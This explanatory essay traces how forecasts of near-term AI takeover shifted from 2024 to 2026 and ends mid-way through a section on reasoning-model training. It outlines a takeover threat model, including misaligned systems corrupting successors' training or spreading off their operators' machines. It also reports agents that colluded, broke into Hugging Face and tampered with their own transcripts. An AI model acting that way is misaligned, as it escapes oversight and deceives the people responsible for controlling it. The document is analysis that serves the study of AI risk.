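# Why stories of near-term, fast AI takeover returned, 2024–2026

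## What timelines, takeoff and takeover mean

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes. Between late 2024 and late 2026, many AI safety researchers, forecasters and heads of AI companies came to expect that AI would soon do the work of AI research, that progress would then speed up sharply, and that the resulting systems might escape human control. The idea was decades old but had gone somewhat out of fashion. Its return was uneven, with expected dates moving closer in early 2025, further away later that year, and closer again in 2026, most abruptly in November.

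The story combines two separate questions: when AI will reach human-level research ability, and how fast it will improve after that. A *timeline* is the time until AI reaches a stated level of ability, and a short timeline is a few years. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months to about a year.

The end points of takeoff are hard to define. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost everything) to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans). Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, finds both terms slippery and proposes watching physical technology instead. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials,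 robots and the like, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software for some months while little changes in the outside world, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months or less. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but this takes years because it requires producing physical computing hardware. Even this "slow" takeoff makes the world unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only research that speeds up modestly or continues at its present pace.

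### Four combinations

The takeover stories combine short timelines with a fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

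Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured short timelines and a slow takeoff, which he called the safest quadrant of a two-by-two matrix. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the passage and tries to defend it. A commenter on the essay objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. The combination is also common as a prediction, if Cotra is right that many people who worry little about AI now expect AGI soon and a transformed world much later.

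Long timelines with a fast takeoff appear in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), where Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that part of him expects an extremely fast takeoff if timelines are long, because so much computing hardware will have accumulated by then. Long timelines with a slow takeoff have few advocates, perhaps because people who expect them see little cause for alarm. In one test run of the same model, AI took over all coding in January 2040 and reached superintelligence in March 2044. That run shows what certain settings produce, and nobody offered it as a prediction.

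People disagree about whether timelines and takeoff speed are linked. In the AI Futures model, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoffs, because some of the same assumptions determine how much automation helps before and after AI takes over coding. The group's earlier model had a feedback loop in which each doubling of research speed took about a third less time than the one before. In the newer model, 17 per cent of all simulations had a feedback loop at least that aggressive, compared with 35 per cent of simulations with very capable AI coders by 2027. Altman and Kokotajlo's point about hardware suggests the opposite link, that a longer wait leads to a faster takeoff because more computing power is available when the right method arrives. Kokotajlo, who helped to build the model, was not sure that its correlation was correct.

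### The chain from research to takeover

The argument for takeover has five steps.

1. AI learns to do AI research.
2. Research accelerates.
3. AI passes human experts.
4. Oversight falls behind.
5. Misaligned systems take control.

AI could plausibly learn to do AI research early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the work is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success, and happens inside companies that have unmatched data about it. Recent training methods suit such work. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to work through a problem at length before answering. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, the model makes many attempts and is rewarded when an automatic check finds its answer correct. Such checks are easy to set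 up for mathematics and code. *Inference scaling* means getting better answers by using more computation each time someone uses a model.

The evidence on whether AI can do research comes from training experiments, benchmarks and company records of who or what writes the code. One much-cited measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put the horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes for 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can score well on any such test without making work faster.

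Capable AI could lead to accelerating research through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. Some writers keep the phrase for systems that design their successors with no human involvement. By November 2026, recursive self-improvement was well under way in the broad sense but had not begun in this narrower one. An *intelligence explosion* is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. A *software intelligence explosion* does so through better algorithms, data and code, without needing more chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved system back to work almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing hardware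 could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

Adding researchers may not speed up progress, because good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If r is 2, one doubling of effort makes software four times as efficient, so the same chips run four times as much AI labour. The next doubling of effort requires twice as much work, but four times the labour finishes it in half the time. If r is 1, labour and the work required both double, so the pace stays the same. If r is 0.5, labour grows only about 1.4-fold, so each doubling of effort takes longer than the last and progress slows. This calculation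 leaves out three other possible obstacles: experiments need hardware and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on hardware mixed, and they found little direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks or long training runs.

Economic models and measurements of pace both bear on this step. Two of these measurements are easily confused. *Labour uplift* is how many times more productive AI makes research staff, while *AI-attributable acceleration* is how many times faster AI makes overall AI progress. The two can differ widely, as METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows. Staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*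 reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Self-reports may be inflated, but labour is also only one input to research, and adding more of it runs into the frictions above. An acceleration of 1.7 times is therefore a much larger change than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity.

AI that surpasses human experts in general is a further step beyond fast AI research. A system that improves at writing training code can test its changes quickly, while advances in biology may have to wait for slower and costlier physical experiments. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general. The relevant evidence comes from head-to-head contests with experts, and AI systems have won some of these, for instance at predicting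 which research ideas will work out. Beyond such contests, people rely on forecasts such as the AI Futures model, whose developers describe its translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

On this account, oversight falls behind because people who do less of the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to spot its flaws. They could have other AI systems check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. The evidence for this part of the account comes from safety testing and incident reports. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The episode is good evidence that current systems can get past current controls, but weaker evidence about whether oversight would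 fail or improve as systems advance, since AI may speed up safety work too.

The last step requires *misaligned AI*, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Chan and colleagues describe two routes to takeover. Such systems could corrupt the training of their successors, or they could spread beyond their operators' computers and persist there. No one can observe a takeover in advance, so the case for it relies on arguments, scenarios, and experiments and incidents that show parts of the behaviour on a small scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, distinguishes three events that "takeover" can cover: the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome; a visible takeover, in which the AIs are clearly in charge; and human extinction. Warnings that humanity may soon "no longer be in control" can refer to any of these.

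A reader can accept the early steps and reject the later ones. Research could accelerate and then stall. Even without misalignment, well-controlled superhuman AI could give a small group of people enormous power, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate danger. Oversight can also be weak before any intelligence explosion, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### Why there was something to return to

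Little in this chain was new. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky kept the idea prominent in discussions of AI risk until the late 2010s. Paul Christiano argued for a slower takeoff in 2018. The idea became less prominent between 2020 and 2022. Language models improved gradually as companies made them larger, and nothing about them resembled a program that rewrites itself overnight. They also looked easier to steer than the AI many had feared. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, recalled that AGI had once seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little of human values, whereas language models come with a great deal of knowledge about what people want. Cotra's influential 2020 report, based on comparisons with the computing power of the human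 brain, gave 2050 as the median date for AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

### Milestones

Forecasters now try to avoid the question of when "AGI" will arrive and ask about narrower milestones. The AI Futures Project uses three that recur throughout the debate:

- An *automated coder* can do all the coding at an AI company without human programmers. The company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.
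- A *superhuman AI researcher* is so good that a company would sooner lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. Besides coding it needs "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As a working test, the group asks whether it could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

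Dates for different milestones are not interchangeable. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028. In November he and his colleagues pointed to 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to achieve, so the difference of about a year between the dates does not show how far his forecast shifted. Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher alone had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The gap between milestones was far wider in a 2023 survey of AI academics, whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every human occupation, although the two sound nearly alike. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which a given probability is reached.

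The term "AGI" makes forecasts even harder to compare, because some people use it for AI that could replace most remote workers and others for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Cotra notes that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately likely to use a less demanding definition. Their takeoff then looks slow partly because they measure it from a less capable starting point. The November forecasts are also conditional on no one deliberately slowing development by much.

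### Scenarios, forecasts and measurements

A scenario illustrates one path in detail, a forecast attaches probabilities to outcomes, and a measurement records something that has already happened. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known scenario of the period, *AI 2027*, which they said depicted "one of many possible futures". The year in the title was their most likely single year for AGI. Their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived) were later, because the possible dates extend much further after the most likely year than before it. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

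Many people took the scenario as a dated prediction. When the group published longer forecasts at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported that a "doom timeline" had been delayed. The group did now expect the full automation of coding three to five years later than before, mainly because it had revised its model of how much AI speeds up research. But the newspaper compared the new forecast with the date in the scenario, even though the same article quoted a post in which Kokotajlo explained that his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when the scenario came out.

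Readers can make a similar mistake with measurements. Many took METR's first study of task lengths, published in 2025, as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the study did not show this. Deriving a date from a measurement always requires further assumptions. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up by a factor of 1.9 and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, a share it called uncertain, as CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They extrapolated from that figure by several methods, which gave central dates for the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz read the same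 METR report and put the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under half.

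## How forecasts and surveys moved, 2024–2026

Forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive changed direction twice between the end of 2024 and November 2026. The predicted dates moved earlier after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, later in the second half of 2025, and earlier again from that December. In November 2026, several prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier by a year or more in a single revision. Large panels of experts and researchers gave far later dates, so the behaviour to explain is mainly that of a fairly small group that watches AI closely and the larger crowd that uses public forecasting sites.

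Forecasters on the site Metaculus have left the most regular record. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when a single software system would first meet a fixed list of tests. A copy of the question on another site, Manifold, has the same title and list. The tests include reliably passing a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges question the system through text, images and audio. Because the tests stay the same, medians from different months can be compared.

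### Reasoning models bring the dates closer

Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, traced the first shift in forecasts to o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. Wiblin, who recorded this account on 29 January 2026, hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers in reducing AI risk. The new models could suddenly do many things that their predecessors had failed at badly. The heads of the leading AI companies began to speak of AGI within a few years, and in April 2025 the *AI 2027* scenario reached a very large audience.

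According to Wiblin, the Metaculus median was July 2031 at the start of 2025. Two saved copies of the question page suggest that it was already falling and would fall further. The copy saved in December 2024 showed January 2032, and the one saved in February 2025 showed April 2030. The pages may be somewhat older than their save dates, so the low point is uncertain.

The best-known forecasters had longer timelines than the excitement suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when work on *AI 2027* began in the summer of 2024, and had moved to 2028 by the time it was published. The scenario nevertheless helped to shorten other people's timelines. His co-authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* focused on a "superhuman coder", which could do the coding side of AI research 30 times as fast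 as a company's best engineer. The group's model gave December 2028 for this milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he added time for undiscovered mistakes and omissions.

Other forecasters doubted that research would speed up much even if AI became good at it. In a pilot study published in August, METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of forecasting world events) how likely a threefold acceleration of AI progress was. It then asked them to suppose that tests had shown AI beating human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Even on that assumption, the median estimate was 20.5 per cent among experts and 18 per cent among superforecasters. News that AI had beaten humans at day-long research tasks would barely have changed their estimates, since many already expected this by 2027.

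### The dates recede

By then optimism had begun to fade. Wiblin describes how many in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, and increasingly realised that it mostly did not. Reasoning models became much better at logic problems but could not book a flight on their own. He also cites estimates that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from inference scaling, or longer thinking, and the world did not have enough chips to repeat this on the same scale.

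Older doubts also grew stronger. AI looked more impressive in demonstrations than it proved in workplaces, and unlike a new employee it did not get better at a job over the first few months. Writing software is also only part of AI research. Improvements get harder to find as a field matures, so a company might need a great deal of AI help just to keep its old pace. Wiblin reports that *AI 2027* left this growing difficulty out of its first model, and that including it pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years.

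The group's December 2025 update drew the most attention. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, as saying that many others had pushed their timelines out as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were. Kokotajlo described his timelines as only "a bit longer still". The old model had given earlier dates than its builders expected, so moving its dates back three to five years required a much smaller change in their own views.

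The Metaculus forecast also moved later, to June 2033 by the end of October 2025 and, according to Wiblin, to November 2033 by late January 2026. He thinks that shift of nearly two and a half years fairly reflects the industry's mood. But it is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In the copy saved in December 2024, the 25th and 75th percentiles were July 2027 and April 2043, almost 16 years apart.

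There is also little sign that AI itself slowed during these months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from about 40 benchmarks, rose twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and the models of late 2025 were on that faster trend. Wiblin cites a review of predictions made at the start of 2025 by mostly bullish forecasters. On average, they were about right on benchmark scores but far too low on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They expected it to grow 2.5-fold to an annual rate of $16 billion, and it reached $30 billion. People lengthened their timelines because they stopped expecting the trend to continue. Wiblin admitted that he was not very confident in the reasoning, since AI companies had always found something new to scale up when the last thing ran out.

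His own forecast that January was that fully automated AI research would shock him in 2027, was imaginable in 2028, and began to feel plausible in 2029 or 2030. Even the sceptics had shortened their forecasts considerably. He cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who once thought an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, now thought it was about ten years away.

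### Coding agents turn the mood again

Wiblin's account was out of date almost as soon as he finished it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a sequel recorded on 3 July, Wiblin (2026) called the earlier account perhaps the worst-timed thing he had ever published. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had come out late in 2025, and over December tens of thousands of programmers found that they could give it substantial projects and let it work unsupervised. In October, the programmer Andrej Karpathy had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind in his profession.

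The obstacles people had been worrying about, such as models' inability to learn on the job, remained. As far as Wiblin could tell, companies had used more data and computing power, and models had become reliable enough at each step of a long task that delegating it finally saved time. Opinion therefore changed partly because models had crossed a threshold. They had improved steadily but became useful suddenly, and many people revised their forecasts when they experienced that usefulness.

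Metaculus forecasters responded modestly. Copies of the question page kept by Longterm Wiki show a forecast of April 2033 on 26 February 2026 and September 2032 on 15 March. Metaculus' own list of questions showed October 2032 on 26 July. By then, the crowd's forecast had reversed about a year of its earlier move to later dates, but it was still more than a year later than at the start of 2025.

Wiblin's timelines also shortened by about a year, which he thought typical of the people he followed. Five developments pointed towards earlier dates. Useful agents had arrived about a year sooner than he had expected, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone had predicted. Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, and Anthropic's Mythos model had jumped three months ahead of the trend. Longer thinking also turned out to be cheaper than he had believed, so he retracted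 part of his January argument. An analysis of METR's tasks by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that AI's cost had stayed at about 3 per cent of a human's as tasks grew longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

Models were still poor at running things, which pointed the other way. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. Wiblin saw the café's survival as a partial success. He did not know whether AI was improving faster at clean tasks or messy ones, and considered this one of the most important open questions in forecasting.

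After weighing all this, he moved each of his categories forward by a year, and now considered automated AI research imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028. He still thought it might take until the mid-2030s. Nobody knew how many skills an AI would need to run research alone, whether current training methods could produce all of them, or how far practice on checkable problems would carry over to other work. A shortage of chips might hold back even a company with no human researchers, and its progress might only double in speed. Wiblin thought these uncertainties explained most of the gap between people who expected superintelligence around 2028 and those who put it 15 to 25 years away.

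Forecasters who had worried early moved in the same direction. Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2018 for a slower takeoff, wrote in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years fitted existing trends. The AI Futures Project reported in August that its timelines had shortened only slightly, but that it had better evidence for them.

Its preferred new method extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2, that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, and that six-week difference moves the date half a year earlier, to late 2027.

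### The jump of November 2026

On 5 November METR published its finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later Lifland and colleagues released the update in which they all expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. Lifland's forecast had moved about three years earlier. Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had moved his about a year earlier, since in August he had given that milestone a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

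The group derived a 1.7-fold acceleration from METR's figures. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 had been under 4 per cent. In August the group had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*, but on this measure events were now five months ahead of the scenario.

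After their model failed, the forecasters relied mostly on simpler calculations. Each extends a recent trend to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line until AI has enough research taste | July or September 2027, depending on the treatment of uncertainty |
| Extend the growth in self-reported labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
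| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the extra uplift that each point on the Epoch index brings | December 2027 if staff reports are accurate; July 2027 if the whole speed-up came in the past year |
| Use a toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
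| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods are cautious in one respect, because they leave out any further speed-up from automation. The second relies on employees' reports of their own productivity, which the group acknowledges may be exaggerated. Davidson's model assumes what sceptics doubt.

In the last and most elaborate method, the group runs its model many times with different settings and discards every run that fails to match the observation. The surviving runs reach the milestone early, partly because most of them already have AI with the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. When the group also required an acceleration of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the runs that matched only the November figure had mostly been growing faster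 than that. Filtering is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if only the model's settings were wrong, but if its structure is wrong, the surviving runs may have matched the observation for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error and reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

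The six dates in the table agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most depend on information about one company, Anthropic, and several use the same staff reports or the same recent rise in scores. An error in the Anthropic data would therefore affect most of them.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Cotra, now at METR, said that some of the evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reported that METR's findings had changed the minds of experts who had thought recursive self-improvement was further off. By 19 November the defence press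 was also covering the story. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) ran there under a headline about superintelligent AI arriving as soon as the following year.

### The forecasts side by side

Surveys of broader groups give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the latest results from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. The median date for AGI was 2050 among AI experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability that most panellists would agree it had done so was 80 per cent. Together, the experts' answers imply a roughly 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so their unconditional median is later. The panel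 answered in April and May, months before METR's report.

| When | Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Impacts' survey of AI academics | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | The same survey | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |
| Start of 2025 | Metaculus, according to Wiblin | First general AI system | July 2031 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, according to Astral Codex Ten | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
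| December 2025 | AI Futures Project, according to the Irish Examiner | Autonomous coding | Early 2030s |
| January 2026 | Metaculus, according to Wiblin | First general AI system | November 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, on the definition above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
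| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50 per cent before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65 per cent before 2028 |

Different milestones explain some of the spread but surely not most of it. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least about as hard to achieve as the panel's AGI, yet the AI Futures forecasters give it roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, more than two decades earlier than the panel's median expert expects AGI. Another difference is that the AI Futures dates apply only if nobody deliberately slows development, while the panel's respondents could take regulation, war or a loss of investment into account.

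### Did the November move go too far?

Zvi Mowshowitz broadly agreed with the direction of the November updates but worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. He wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that it would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher had appeared by the end of 2028. He pointed out that when growth feeds on itself, a small error in the estimated growth rate greatly changes the predicted date. In *AI #195*, on 19 November, he said that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

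In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who changed their minds abruptly should have done so sooner. He noted that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The public evidence had been ambiguous, however. In July Wiblin had leaned towards explaining the Mythos jump by the model's great size. If that was right, similar jumps would follow whenever a company trained a new largest-ever model, and progress would return to its old rate in between, though he warned that two data points could not settle the matter. In November, scores from released models alone were still consistent with that explanation, but the unreleased models that Anthropic showed METR made it much harder to defend.

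Ramez Naam makes a more thorough objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that influential forecasts depend on benchmarks with tidy, checkable tasks. In records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google, he finds much weaker performance on real research, and he finds that the gap between forecast and reality at OpenAI widened from June to October. He thinks the forecasters did what they could before such records existed, but should now revise their views.

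Mother Jones also noted the difference between companies. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. It also published richer data than METR, which couldn't include the most important evidence because Anthropic had redacted it. OpenAI's result weakens the idea that capable models automatically and greatly speed up progress wherever researchers use them. It is weaker evidence against the forecast, which requires only that one leading company reach the milestone. Mother Jones also reported that most people in the AI safety community, though alarmed, still thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

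### How earlier forecasts turned out

Many of the shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of progress with his own predictions and those of various groups. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

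Todd, who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, was among its more bullish members. He predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He expected AI to score 23 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Most forecasters thought that METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success would reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed that by July.

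Todd blames two mistakes for his own inaccurate forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 per cent represents about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so low scores can rise quickly.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on test scores, but it is much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion because Todd scored no questions about one. Most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by this point. His end-of-2026 revenue forecast for the leading developers, $225 billion, may prove too high.

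### Shared sources and self-selected groups

A forecast adds evidence about AI only to the extent that the forecaster knows something others do not. Forecasters who change their views together may have learned separately that the world has changed, or they may have read the same document. In November 2026, most had read the same report by METR. Lifland and colleagues named it as the biggest single influence on their update, Rodriguez's account for 80,000 Hours was about it, and Cotra works for METR. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR acknowledged in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

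The overlap extends to the models' inputs. In August, Kokotajlo set his five-month doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. He then found it striking that three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on coding uplift, revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same answer. The same update conceded that the forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

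These forecasters weren't a random sample, either. Metaculus users volunteer, and someone who thinks advanced AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career forecasting it. That probably makes published timelines shorter than those of equally well-informed people who do other things. But a wider sample doesn't guarantee accuracy. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems that each carried a million-dollar reward) was about 2054. In September 2026 an OpenAI model appeared to have solved one, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the result. Todd, who follows the field for a living, had given AI a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

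## What the training of reasoning models showed

Forecasts changed at the end of 2024 because OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, seemed to offer a new way to make AI more capable. Until then, companies had improved language models mostly through *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge amount of text. A reasoning model is also pre-trained, but it then practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI kept the details of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so outsiders can see how such training works.

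### How a model learns from its own attempts

DeepSeek turned a pre-trained model into a reasoning model called R1-Zero without first training it on worked solutions. The training repeated four steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per problem and 32 problems at a time. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program marks each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek added a second reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.
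3. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group.
4. The training adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write the attempts that beat the average and less likely to write the others.

The method's name is Group Relative Policy Optimization. The third step uses this formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards in the group) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

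Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the standard deviation measures how much the rewards vary. The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's "advantage".

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training therefore reinforces each correct attempt three times as strongly as it discourages each wrong one. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

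The fourth step changes the model to raise the following quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρᵢ × Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

The ratio ρᵢ is the probability that the adjusted model would write attempt i, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. Making a correct attempt more likely raises the total, but "clip" limits the gain. If ε were 0.2, the total would stop rising once a correct attempt had become 20 per cent more likely, which would limit how much one lucky batch could change the model. The last term penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, where D measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty. DeepSeek set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change a great deal over the whole run.

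The reward applies to a whole attempt, so the model gets no information about which line of reasoning helped. But useful habits appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones, so training over thousands of problems makes them more common. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had rewarded none of these habits directly, though the original model had presumably been trained on plenty of text in which people check their work.

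### The results that changed minds

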